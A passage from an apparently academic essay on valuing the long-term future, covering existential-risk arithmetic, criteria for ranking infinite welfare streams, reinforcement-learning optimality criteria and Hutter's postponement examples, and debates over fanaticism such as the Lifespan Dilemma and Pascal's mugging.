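| One in a million | 167,000 | 80,000 | 32,000 | 23 |

A long dangerous period makes the safe future after it hard to reach, whatever anyone does now. Thorstad compares two people who face a 20% chance of dying each day. One is in danger only for the weekend, so it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving today. The other is in danger all year, so surviving today hardly changes the chance of living to see the next year, and the money would do more good making the remaining days pleasant.

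Even a small chance that the danger will pass can dominate an optimiser's calculation. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the risk falls to one in a million per century after this one, and otherwise it stays at one in six, removing this century's risk is worth about 168 centuries. To keep the value near one century, a sceptic has to be almost certain that the risk won't fall like this, or object to giving small probabilities so much weight.

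### Will the danger pass?

This example assumes a very large fall in risk. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000 over the next century. To reduce the total risk to one in a million, people would therefore have to eliminate nearly all human-caused risk and also cut the natural risk a hundredfold. If they reduced only the human-caused risk, the natural risk would remain, and removing this century's risk would be worth about 1,700 centuries.

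People who think the risk of extinction is high now often point to new technology as the reason. Later technology will probably be more powerful, so to expect the risk to fall, they need some reason to think that protection will improve faster than the means of destruction.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord thinks humanity as a whole could acquire virtues such as patience and unity, even if individuals change little. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a rapid fall in risk. He argues that a country with 5% of the world's population would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction if it cared about everyone. Even if risk fell twentyfold after this century, removing this century's risk would be worth only 20 centuries. As for patience, voters may reject a government that is much more patient than they are.

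In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued on economic grounds that as people get richer, extra consumption improves their lives less and they would lose more from extinction, so they should move workers and research from consumer goods to safety. In his model, extinction risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. Under a range of assumptions, if resources are used in the best way, risk first rises and then falls towards zero fast enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years.

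Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a fall in risk, but he doubts that it fits the main dangers. Engineered pandemics and hostile AI come from advances in technology, and they could become more dangerous even if consumption stopped growing. Research on safety can also create danger. A system that deflects asteroids from Earth could also steer one towards it, and Ord opposes developing such systems for that reason. The model also describes what societies should do, but in practice each country gets only part of the benefit from making the world safer, so it has an incentive to leave the expense to others.

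Settling other planets would protect against natural disasters, since two planets are unlikely to suffer a huge asteroid strike at about the same time. It would help much less against a pathogen that people could carry between planets, or an AI able to control everything on Earth. Colonies around distant stars might have years of warning because nothing can travel faster than light, but settling them would take many millennia. By then, a steady one-in-six risk per century would almost certainly have ended humanity.

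Thorstad sets aside the possibility that an advanced AI could make civilisation safe by putting it under a single authority able to prevent later catastrophes. This omission matters because some people who expect the greatest danger to come from AI also expect AI to end the danger. In Bostrom's 2026 timing model, individuals similarly face one risky launch and then a low death rate of 1 in 1,400 a year. But Bostrom assumes that rate, and it concerns individual lifespans rather than the survival of civilisation.

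A single authority could also prolong the future without making it good, as in Greaves and MacAskill's example of an AI that enforces a dictator's ideology. If each safe century were worth a tenth as much as this one, removing this century's risk would be worth about 17,000 centuries instead of 167,000. If life under that authority were worse than not living at all, the second term in the formula would be negative, and its size would grow with every century the authority survived.

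## Endless futures in which no finite period counts

In Thorstad's model, the value of a safe future grows without limit as the later risk of extinction falls towards zero, and at zero the formula gives no number. Any sum of welfare has the same problem if the future is endless, the good in it does not fade and later years keep their full weight. Nobody knows whether the future is endless, but economists often assume an endless one because any last year they picked would be arbitrary. Engineers do the same for machines with no planned end date.

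### Three streams of welfare

Suppose a society has to choose between three streams of welfare:

- A gives 1 unit a year forever.
- B gives nothing for 100 years, then 1 unit a year forever.
- C gives nothing for 100 years, then 1.001 units a year forever.

All three totals are infinite, so comparing them can't even show that A is better than B, although A is better for everyone in the first century and worse for nobody.

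One substitute for the total is the *long-run average*, the average per year as the number of years grows without limit. B's average is 0.9 over the first 1,000 years and 0.9999 over the first million, and it approaches 1. A's average is also 1, so A and B rank equally despite B's lost century. They would still rank equally if B lost its first hundred million years. C's average approaches 1.001, so C ranks above A.

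The *overtaking criterion* instead ranks one stream above another if the first stream's running total stays ahead from some date onward. From year 100, A is 100 units ahead of B, so A ranks above B. A is also 100 units ahead of C in year 100, but C then gains 0.001 units a year on A, passes it after 100,100 years and stays ahead, so C ranks above A.

With a discount rate *δ*, A is worth 1/*δ* and C is worth 1.001 × exp(−100*δ*)/*δ*. C is worth more than A only if *δ* is below ln(1.001)/100, or about 0.001% a year. A is worth more than B at any positive rate.

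| Rule | A or B? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted total | Both infinite | Both infinite |
| Long-run average | Tie | C |
| Overtaking | A | C |
| Discounting at 3% a year | A | A |
| Discounting at one in a million a year | A | C |

Among the rules that can compare these streams, only the long-run average ignores the present entirely. Overtaking counts every lost year in full, so a temporary later gain may be too small to make up for the loss. If B gave 2 units a year instead of 1 for the fifty years after the lost century, A would still be 50 units ahead. But any permanent gain, however small, eventually outweighs the loss. If C gave 1.000000001 units a year, it would pass A only after about 100 billion years, a hundred times as long as the Earth is expected to stay habitable, and overtaking would still rank C first.

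Under discounting, a future gain can also outweigh a present loss if it is large enough. At a discount rate of one in a million a year, a permanent gain of about 0.01% makes up for the lost century. At 3%, later welfare would have to be 20 times as high.

Lauwers (2014) reports in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* that Kenneth Arrow considered a case much like the choice between A and C. An investment by the first generation brings benefits forever. Without discounting, the total gain exceeds any finite loss, so the best plan almost sacrifices that generation. Arrow thought it reasonable to treat all generations alike but unacceptable to demand such heavy saving from any of them. Lauwers replies that this assumes later generations will be at least as well off. If growth gave way to decline, neglecting them would be more serious.

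Neither the average nor overtaking can rank every pair of streams. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, describes a stream that gives 1 unit for one year, 0 for two years, 1 for four years, 0 for eight and so on. Its running average swings between about one third and two thirds forever. If the good years gave 2 units instead of 1, the running total would repeatedly move ahead of A's and fall behind again, so neither method could rank the two.

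### Average reward, bias and Blackwell optimality

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that an endless sum of rewards may have no finite value, and avoids this by giving earlier rewards more weight.

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process. At each step the program is in some state and chooses an action, which together determine its expected reward and its chance of moving to every other state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) describes the long-run average reward per step, or *gain*, as one way to compare policies that run forever. If three policies produced the streams above, A and B would each have a gain of 1 and C would have a gain of 1.001.

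*Bias* can break a tie between policies with the same gain. It is the sum of the differences between each reward and the gain, which is 0 for A and −100 for B. A bias-optimal policy has the highest bias among those with the highest gain, so A is bias-optimal if B is the only alternative. If C is available, it ranks first because it has a higher gain, whatever its bias.

A policy is *Blackwell optimal* if it is best at every discount factor close enough to 1. The discount factor is the weight on a reward one step later, so a factor of 0.97 means a discount rate of about 3%. This criterion also ranks A above B and C above both. It is slightly stricter than bias. A single reward adds the same amount to bias whether it comes this year or next, but a Blackwell-optimal policy has to take it this year.

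*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) traces these ideas to the 1960s. Howard studied gain in 1960, Blackwell studied discounting in 1962, and Veinott introduced a series of increasingly selective criteria in 1969. According to *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020), that series starts with gain optimality, followed by bias optimality, and ends with Blackwell optimality.

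*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has a discount factor threshold above which any policy that is optimal under discounting is also Blackwell optimal. For the three streams, the threshold is about 0.99999. If a designer sets the factor at 0.99, the program chooses A. At 0.999999, the program still discounts later rewards, but too little to protect the first century.

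### Endless postponement

An optimiser with an endless future may also put off a benefit forever. In Hutter's example, an agent's only reward is a one-off prize that grows the longer it waits to collect. In year *k* the prize is (*k* − 1)/*k*, which is 0.5 in year 2, 0.9 in year 10 and 0.99 in year 100. An agent that knows it will last *m* years should collect in year *m*. The wait grows with *m*, and an agent that plans for an endless life never collects and gets nothing, though it could have had almost 1.

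The long-run average can't rule out never collecting the prize, because one prize adds nothing to an average over endless time, so never collecting ties with every other plan. The overtaking criterion ranks never collecting last, but it ranks every collection date below a later one, so no date is best. An agent that waits whenever waiting another year is an improvement will wait forever.

A short horizon doesn't help if it moves forward with the agent. Hutter considers an agent that looks only one step ahead. Each year it does better by waiting to collect the next year, so it never collects.

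Discounting gives the agent a reason to stop waiting. At 3% a year it should collect in year 6, and at 0.01% in about year 100. Someone who rejects discounting could collect as soon as the prize is within 1% of its maximum, which also happens in year 100, but she would have to choose the 1% threshold herself.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter gives a second example under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". After √*l* consecutive days of work, an agent can take *l* days of holiday, and only holidays have value. With 110 days to live, it should work for 10 days and then take 100 off. With 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and then take 10,000 off. As its lifespan grows without limit, it puts the holiday off indefinitely, so it works every day and never takes the holiday.

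This failure is easier to avoid than the one with the growing prize. The agent could work one day and take one off, then work two and take four off, then work three and take nine off, and so on. After a hundred rounds it would have spent 98.5% of its days on holiday, and the share would keep rising towards 100%. The agent fails because it plans for a single final date and keeps postponing it. The long-run average would be a good objective here, since it is 1 for this plan and 0 for endless work.

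Stream C can lead to the same trap. Once the first century is over, people could give up another hundred years of welfare to raise the level by a further 0.001 units. The overtaking criterion would favour the sacrifice each time. If every generation followed it, nobody would ever have any welfare, and everyone would have been better off with A.

### Hutter's horizon problem

Hutter's second example comes from his work on AIXI, a theoretical agent that he expects to be optimal in a very general sense. He says the model's only significant arbitrary choice is its horizon. A fixed lifespan would be a natural choice, but people often don't know in advance how long they will let a system run. Constant discounting avoids a final date, but Hutter notes that "[e]very damping introduces a time scale," since the designer still has to pick a rate, and the rate determines how far ahead the agent effectively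 plans.

Hutter also considers weights that make an agent look further ahead as it gets older. If year *k* has weight 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), the years from *k* onward have a total weight of 1/*k*. The first *k* of those years have half of that weight, so a 30-year-old agent effectively plans about 30 years ahead and a 1,000-year-old agent about 1,000. He thinks people's plans may follow roughly this pattern. These weights are tied to fixed dates, unlike a horizon that moves forward with the agent, so the agent has no reason to change its mind later.

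But the choice between A and C then depends on when the count of years begins. For a society in year *k*, the next century holds 100/(*k* + 100) of the remaining weight. That is 99% in year 1, so a new society would choose A by a wide margin. After year 100,000, the share is less than 0.1%, so the society would choose C. A government would therefore protect the next century if it counted from its own founding, but sacrifice it if it counted from the origin of our species, over 300,000 years ago.

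Hutter also proves a link between discounting and the long-run average. If an agent's average reward approaches a limit as its lifespan grows, and the discounted value of its remaining future, expressed as a weighted average, approaches a limit as time passes, then the two limits are equal, whatever discount weights the agent uses. For B that limit is 1, because everyone after the first century has 1 unit a year ahead of them. The long-run average therefore matches the value B would have for someone living long after the bad century, and leaves out the people who lived through it.

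### Equal treatment of all generations

In the 1960s, economists began to ask which conditions a ranking of endless streams could satisfy. Lauwers reviews the results. Tjalling Koopmans considered complete rankings of all streams in which welfare stays within some bounds. He imposed five conditions:

- Changes that are small for every generation cannot drastically change a stream's place in the ranking.
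- The first generation's welfare makes a difference in at least one case.
- Tradeoffs among some generations do not depend on what the other generations get.
- If two streams begin the same way, removing the shared first period and moving everything else one period earlier does not change their order.
- If every generation is at least as well off in one stream as in another, that stream is at least as good.

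Koopmans proved that any such ranking must use a discounted sum,

(1 − *α*)[*u*(*x*₁) + *αu*(*x*₂) + *α*²*u*(*x*₃) + …]

where *x*₁ is what the first generation gets, *u* turns it into value, and *α* is between 0 and 1. The conditions do not fix *α*, which can be as close to 1 as anyone likes, but it can't equal 1.

Koopmans preferred to treat generations equally but accepted discounting for mathematical reasons. In his 1975 Nobel lecture, he called its effect on distant generations "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin," saying that it only denies them a permanently higher level of consumption that would require present generations to give up a great deal, as C would.

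Lauwers gives an example in which discounting looks worse. People can cut a forest sustainably and have 0.25 units per generation forever. Or they can take 0.1 units per generation for *n* generations, then 1 unit per generation for the next *n*, which leaves nothing for anyone afterwards. At a discount rate of 3% per generation, the best *n* is 27, and that plan is worth 0.30 on a scale where sustainable cutting is worth 0.25. The forest is gone after 54 generations. At 0.1%, it lasts about 1,600 generations, and lowering the rate further delays its destruction but doesn't prevent it.

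In 1965, Peter Diamond tested whether a ranking could avoid discounting. He used two conditions that also appear in most later work. *Anonymity* requires that swapping the welfare of two generations leaves a stream equally good. *Strong Pareto* requires that a stream is better if at least one generation gains and none loses. Diamond showed that no complete ranking of streams with welfare between 0 and 1 satisfies both conditions and Koopmans's continuity condition, the first in the list above. He credited the result to Menahem Yaari.

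Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, show that dropping continuity does not help if the ranking has to give each stream a numerical score. No score satisfies both anonymity and strong Pareto, and two possible welfare levels, 0 and 1, are enough to prove it:

1. Assign each generation a different fraction between 0 and 1, so that every fraction is used once. For any number *p* between 0 and 1, let stream *x*(*p*) give 1 unit to generations whose fraction is below *p* and 0 to the rest.
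2. Raise one of the zeros to 1 and call the new stream *y*(*p*). By strong Pareto, *y*(*p*) has a higher score than *x*(*p*), so there is a gap between their scores.
3. Take a larger number *q*. Stream *x*(*q*) gives 1 unit to infinitely many generations that have 0 in *x*(*p*). After at most one swap, it is better than *y*(*p*) for some generations and worse for none, so its score is higher.
4. The gaps for different values of *p* therefore never overlap. Each gap contains a fraction that no other gap contains. But there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such score can exist.

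Weaker versions of Pareto sometimes avoid the conflict, but they can permit implausible rankings. *Weak Pareto* requires an improvement only when every generation gains. If the only possible levels are 0 and 1, a rule can satisfy both Weak Pareto and anonymity by giving stream A a score of 1 and every other stream a score of 0. This rule ranks B no higher than endless misery at level 0.

Economists have looked for conditions in between. According to *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020), no anonymous score exists even if it has to respond only when infinitely many generations gain. Petri found an explicit formula for cases with finitely many welfare levels, but it is guaranteed to respond only when a lasting share of all generations gains. That doesn't cover B's lost century, because a hundred years is a vanishing share of an endless future. *A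 Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) is among the latest papers on the problem.

The overtaking criterion satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto but leaves some pairs of streams unranked. It also cannot serve as an optimiser's objective in the strict sense, because no assignment of numerical scores to streams preserves its rankings. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007) prove this in *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams*.

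### Complete rankings that nobody can write down

A ranking can be complete without using scores. In 1980, Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that complete rankings can satisfy both anonymity and strong Pareto. He first ranked one stream above another whenever a finite number of swaps would make it better for some generations and worse for none. This puts A above B but leaves A and C unranked, because after any finite number of swaps C still has a hundred bad years and A still has less in the other years. Svensson then used a theorem to fill in the missing comparisons.

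Equal treatment therefore does not by itself require choosing C. *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers, 2009) describes a complete ranking that satisfies both conditions and gives priority to the worst-off generations. It would put A above C, because the worst-off generations have 1 unit in A and nothing in C. The sacrifice of the first century comes from adding up gains and losses across generations.

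These complete rankings are problematic because they depend on the axiom of choice, which says that one can pick an item from each of infinitely many sets even without a rule for picking. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, shows that this dependence is unavoidable. He considers streams with welfare anywhere between 0 and 1, and requires a ranking to be complete, to be consistent from one comparison to the next, and to satisfy anonymity and only weak Pareto. Using the standard axioms of set theory and the limited form of choice that most economics uses, one can neither prove nor disprove that such a ranking exists. Even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can define a particular ranking and prove that it meets the conditions.

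Lauwers reaches a similar conclusion when the only welfare levels are 0 and 1, provided the ranking counts it as an improvement whenever infinitely many generations gain and none loses. He adapts a remark by the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who compared such existence proofs to news that a treasure exists without saying where, and adds that nobody will ever find a ranking of this kind.

Zame also claimed that any anonymous ranking must leave almost all pairs of streams tied or unranked. In a forthcoming correction to his paper, Greinecker and Nielsen give a counterexample, an anonymous ranking that strictly orders almost every pair, but they confirm that the results above still hold. Their ranking also relies on the axiom of choice. The claim remains true of the overtaking criterion and the long-run average. If welfare in two streams varies at random between 0 and 1 each year, their running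 totals almost certainly keep overtaking each other, and both averages approach one half.

This is less of a problem for somebody choosing among a few options than for somebody trying to write an objective that covers every possible case. The overtaking criterion ranks A, B and C, even though it fails to rank most random pairs.

### Chichilnisky's criterion

Chichilnisky (1996), in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, starts from two different conditions, which rule out dictatorship by the present and by the future. Under a *dictatorship of the present*, whenever one stream ranks above another, there is some date after which no change in welfare could reverse the order. Discounting has this property if welfare is bounded. Suppose welfare can never exceed 2 units a year and the discount rate is 3%. If welfare is 1 in A and 0 in C for the first 37 years, A ranks above C even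 if everyone afterwards has 0 in A and 2 in C.

Under a *dictatorship of the future*, no change limited to a finite period matters. The long-run average has this property, which is why it treats A and B as equally good. Chichilnisky finds that discounting, long-run averages and overtaking all fail her requirements.

According to Asheim, an economist who works on the same problem, combining her two conditions with a numerical score and sensitivity to every generation's interests gives what she calls a sustainable preference. It has the form

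*θ* × (discounted sum) + (1 − *θ*) × (long-run level)

where *θ* is between 0 and 1. The discounted part gives the present some influence, and the long-run part does the same for the endless future.

Suppose the discount rate is 3%, both parts have a weight of one half, and the discounted sum is scaled so that 1 unit a year forever is worth 1. A is then worth 1, while B and C are each worth about 0.53. Giving up the first century is worthwhile only if welfare afterwards is at least 1.9 times as high, compared with 20 times under discounting alone. C would rank above A only if *θ* were below about 0.1%. A large enough permanent gain can still justify sacrificing the present, so this protects the present less than a minimum level of welfare that no gain can override.

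Each of these three streams settles at a constant, so its long-run level is easy to identify. For streams that never settle, the general form of the criterion relies on a mathematical object that again depends on the axiom of choice and has no explicit description.

Chichilnisky's criterion can also lead to endless postponement. Suppose a century at zero welfare would raise welfare from 1 to 2 forever afterwards. With the same weights, making the sacrifice now is worth 1.05 and never making it is worth 1. But starting in 100 years is worth 1.48, because the long-run level is the same and discounting gives the lost century less weight. Each further delay brings the value closer to 1.5, so no starting date is best, and people who keep waiting end up with a value of 1.

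In *Avoiding extinction*, Chichilnisky (2009) says her criterion is equivalent to maximising discounted welfare subject to a condition on long-run survival. If people can meet such a condition equally well by acting later, each generation that discounts future welfare has a reason to leave the sacrifice to the next.

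## Very small chances of very long lives

Even a finite future can outweigh the present. If the value of a longer life has no ceiling, an agent that maximises expected value will give up any sure good for a tiny chance of a long enough life. Philosophers call the general view *fanaticism*: for any sure good and any probability above zero, a chance of some larger good at that probability is better than the sure good.

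### The Lifespan Dilemma

In 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, turned an argument by Wei Dai into a story about a series of trades. A person has an 80% chance of living for 10^(10^10) years, which is 1 followed by 10 billion zeros. Otherwise she will die within the hour. For a penny, a being whose word she trusts will extend the possible long life to 10^(10^(10^10)) years, but her chance of getting it will fall by a millionth of its value, to 79.99992%. The being then keeps making the same kind of offer, free of charge.

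Each trade looks excellent. If she values years in proportion to their number, a life only 1.000002 times as long would more than make up for the lower probability. Even if she cares only about the number of zeros in her lifespan, the first trade raises that number from 10 billion to 10^(10^10).

After *n* trades, her chance is 0.8 × 0.999999ⁿ. The table gives the length of the life as a tower of tens, so 10^(10^10) is a tower of three.

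| Trades accepted | Tens in the tower | Chance of the long life |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 80% |
| 1 | 4 | 79.99992% |
| 693,000 | about 693,000 | 40% |
| 4.4 million | about 4.4 million | 1% |
| 2.3 billion | about 2.3 billion | about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |

By the last row she is almost certain to die within the hour. The being then offers to restore her original 80% chance for another penny. Most people would pay, and if she does too, she will have the same chance she had at the start and two pennies less.

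A value curve that rises extremely slowly delays the problem but does not remove it. If she values a life by the number of tens in its tower, she should stop after about a million trades, when her chance is 29%, because one more ten would add less than a millionth to the value. But Yudkowsky also describes offers that lengthen life much faster, and as long as the curve has no ceiling, some offer is generous enough to keep her trading. According to steven0461 and Yudkowsky in *Lifespan Dilemma*, rejecting the final gamble seems to require either a bounded utility function or no longer maximising expected utility.

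### Pascal's mugging

The person in Yudkowsky's story knows her chances, but in Bostrom's 2009 dialogue "Pascal's Mugging," Pascal has only a stranger's promise. The stranger, who is unarmed, asks for Pascal's wallet and says he will come back with an enormous reward. Pascal hardly believes him, but if Pascal puts the chance at one in a quadrillion, the stranger can promise more than a quadrillion times what the wallet is worth.

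One answer is that bigger promises are less credible. If a promise ten times as large is less than a tenth as likely to be kept, raising the promise lowers its expected value, and Pascal should keep his wallet. However, his doubt may not grow that fast. If he thinks there is a 1 in 10²⁰ chance that the stranger has unlimited powers and is telling the truth, that chance stays the same whatever the stranger promises. This answer also doesn't resolve the Lifespan Dilemma, where the chances are known.

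### Fanaticism, timidity or a circle

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the problem goes beyond expected value. In its version, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a 99.9% chance, then keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by 10 and the chance by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket gives 10^50,000 years with a chance of less than 1 in 10²¹.

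They prove that every way of ranking such gambles has at least one of three unwelcome features:

- Fanaticism, which they call recklessness.
- *Timidity*, which means that a slight loss of probability sometimes outweighs any gain in the size of the payoff, however strictly one defines "slight".
- A failure of *transitivity*, which means that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

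The proof follows the devil's method. If a ranking is not timid, then for some definition of "slight", such as 0.1%, a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight loss of probability. The proof starts with any sure good and reduces its probability by 0.1% at a time, raising the payoff enough to make each gamble better than the one before. About 27,600 steps bring the probability down to one in a trillion. If the ranking is transitive, the last gamble is better than the sure good. The same method works for any other probability above zero, so the ranking is fanatical.

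Beckstead and Thomas say little about giving up transitivity, though they think their paradox is a fair reason to take the idea more seriously. Yudkowsky's example of the two pennies shows one drawback of giving it up. An optimiser cannot give up transitivity, because it ranks options by a single number and such a ranking is always transitive. Its objective therefore has to be either fanatical or timid.

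### A ceiling on value

For an optimiser that maximises expected value, timidity means having a ceiling on value. Someone who values *T* years at 1 − exp(−*T*/40), the bounded curve used earlier, refuses Yudkowsky's first offer because 10^(10^10) years are already worth almost exactly the maximum. She accepts the devil's first three swaps, which give her a 99.7% chance of 1,000 years, and refuses the fourth.

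The same curve makes her very cautious in less extreme cases. Once she can count on about 553 years, she will not accept a one-in-a-million risk of immediate death for a longer life, however long. A healthy person in her early twenties runs about that much risk every half day.

Beckstead and Thomas compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads brings 10 billion years of happy life and tails brings an hour of misery. In the second, heads brings 10⁸⁰ years of happy life and tails brings an hour and one second of misery. If the value of 10 billion happy years is close enough to the ceiling, the extra second of misery matters more than the extra happy years, and the first toss is better.

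In ethics, a ceiling on the total value of the world can also make present choices depend on the distant past. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose records describe a long and happy history, but whose historians can't rule out a conspiracy theory that earlier generations hid a terrible past. If the records are true, the world is already near the ceiling, and a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. So it may be better to help a few people in a way that works only if the conspiracy theory is true. The ceiling was supposed to stop optimisers from chasing unlikely outcomes, but here it encourages them to do so.

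Kosonen (2022) raises another problem in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*. If the value of an outcome is the sum of the value in people's lives, an optimiser that puts an upper limit on that sum will sometimes choose a gamble that is better for nobody and worse for some people. A limit on how bad an outcome can be is even harder to accept, because another year of suffering does not seem to matter less after many others.

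### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of this idea.

In the Lifespan Dilemma, a rule of ignoring chances below some threshold stops the trading far too late. With a threshold of one in a million, the person accepts about 13.6 million trades before her chance of survival falls below it. A threshold of 1% would stop her after 4.4 million trades, but she would then also have to ignore a 1 in 200 chance of a fatal accident in everyday life.

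The rule also depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas consider an offer of a 50% chance of ten happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. Under the rule, somebody who lists these ways separately ignores them all and sees no value in the offer.

They repair this by ignoring the tails instead. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 100,000. The optimiser sets aside the best and worst results, up to a total probability of 1 in 100,000 at each end, and uses them only to break ties. This gives the same answer however finely the ten years are divided. But creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is now no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. The repaired rule also accepts many long shots. However large a sure good is, the rule ranks a 1.1 in 100,000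 chance of some larger good above it.

Risks below the threshold can add up as well. Someone who ignores a one-in-a-million risk of death every day for 80 years has about a 3% chance of dying from it. If 8 billion people each ignore such a risk once, about 8,000 of them die. Anyone using the rule has to specify whether the threshold applies to a single act, a lifetime or everybody's acts together, because the choice changes which risks can be ignored.

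Repetition is also central to Monton's argument for ignoring small probabilities. Maximising expected value works well over enough gambles, but people live only once and don't have time for a very unlikely gamble to succeed. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, finds this plausible for choices about one's own life. He thinks it is weaker in ethics, because how well the world goes depends on the separate decisions of a great many people, and over enough decisions even very unlikely gambles succeed.

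That reply works best when the gambles are independent and the chance of winning is not too small. If 8 billion people each took a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ gamble every second for a billion years, they would make about 10²⁶ attempts, and almost certainly nobody would win. Wilkinson suggests that the world may contain infinitely many decision-makers, which would solve this problem if true. But gambles on human survival are not independent, since humanity can go extinct only once.

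### Risk aversion

A value curve can explain refusing the devil's later swaps only if it expresses extreme caution, beyond the ordinary kind. This is because a curve can bend sharply and still have no ceiling, as in the earlier example of counting the zeros in a lifespan.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed another approach, in which a cautious person gives extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. A chance *p* of a good outcome, with nothing otherwise, then counts as some smaller number *r*(*p*). If *r*(*p*) is *p*², for example, a one-in-a-million chance counts as one in a trillion, so the prize has to be a million times larger to justify the same sacrifice. But if value has no upper limit, a prize that large exists. In the Lifespan Dilemma, the lower probability in each trade now reduces the gamble's value to her by two millionths instead of one, and she still accepts every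 trade.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks the alternatives are worse than fanaticism. In his main example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research on computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson accepts that funding the research is better, even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

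He admits that this seems wrong, but he doesn't trust people's reactions to small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, participants would not pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These mistakes are a reason for caution about intuitions, but they don't show that the intuition against a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ gamble is mistaken.

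A more direct argument starts from Wilkinson's view that multiplying every outcome by the same amount should not change which gamble is better. The bounded curve breaks this principle. Someone who uses the curve prefers a 50% chance of 10 years to a certain 4 years, but prefers a certain 400 years to a 50% chance of 1,000. That seems reasonable for one person's lifespan, since later years may add less. It is harder to defend when the outcomes are numbers of people saved, because the thousandth person's life matters as much as the first person's. A rule that ignores small probabilities can avoid this problem, but only by having a sharp cutoff like the one at the threshold.

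Wilkinson's most original argument involves uncertainty about the past. Suppose someone would rather save one life for certain than take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of lives, however large. Neither choice affects ancient India, but if she ranks outcomes by all the good there ever was or will be, both totals include the good in ancient India. Now suppose she is extremely unsure how much good that was. Her estimates are spread over billions of lives, and far more extreme figures are a real possibility.

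Saving one life raises the total by one, which hardly changes the chance of reaching any given level. The gamble has a one-in-a-billion chance of raising the total enormously, and otherwise does nothing. Wilkinson shows that with enough uncertainty of the right kind, and a large enough prize, the gamble is at least as likely as saving the life to reach any given level, and more likely to reach some. Almost every theory of choice then ranks the gamble higher.

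After years of archaeology, she might learn how much good ancient India contained. Whatever she learned, she would go back to preferring the sure life. So she has to choose the gamble now while knowing that more information would change her mind. Wilkinson finds this deeply irrational and thinks it is better to accept fanaticism from the start.

### Russell's criticism

But fanatics have the same problem. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, argues that the general principle behind Wilkinson's argument is inconsistent with fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas discuss a gamble that helps show why. A ticket has a 1/2 chance of giving 2 years of life, a 1/4 chance of 4 years, a 1/8 chance of 8 years and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite if each year counts equally. Somebody with two such tickets who scratches one will find a finite number, and will prefer the unscratched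 ticket whatever that number is. She knows before scratching either ticket that she will prefer the other one, even though the two are equally good at that point.

Russell also examines an argument by Beckstead and Thomas against timidity. Suppose one option has some chance of creating a huge number of lives in our galaxy, and the other has a much smaller chance of creating far fewer. The first is clearly better. Now suppose a distant galaxy will contain some lives in exactly the cases where the first option would succeed. A timid optimiser that adds those lives to both totals may no longer rank the first option higher, although neither option affects that galaxy.

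It seems that a good ranking should ignore anything that is the same whichever option one takes. Russell calls this *separability* and shows that it can't always hold if only the number of happy lives matters. He uses three lotteries that depend on *n*, the number of flips a fair coin takes to come up heads, and on one extra coin.

| Lottery | Happy lives if the extra coin is heads | Happy lives if it is tails |
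|---|---|---|
| W | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ |
| X | 1 | 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 |
| Y | 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 | 1 |
| W here and W far away | 2ⁿ⁺¹ | 2ⁿ⁺¹ |
| X here and Y far away | 2ⁿ⁺¹ | 2ⁿ⁺¹ |

W has a 1/2 chance of 2 lives, a 1/4 chance of 4 and a 1/8 chance of 8. X and Y each have the same chances of 1, 3 and 7 lives, so W is better than either. By separability, W in both places must be better than X here and Y far away. But the last two rows are identical, so neither combination can be better than the other.

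This weakens the argument for fanaticism without refuting it. The contradiction arises only for lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes, while the case with the distant galaxy has only a few. Russell says that restricted versions of separability, together with stronger assumptions elsewhere, still support fanaticism, but he does not claim to know whether it is true.

Fanatics also have trouble if an infinite good is possible. If a tiny chance of a long enough finite life is better than any sure good, the same chance of an endless life must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that an infinite good is impossible. They could build an excellent finite society, but if they were fanatics, they would probably use nearly all their resources to look for the infinite good instead, and would keep looking until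 they were completely certain it did not exist.

### Doubt about which view is right

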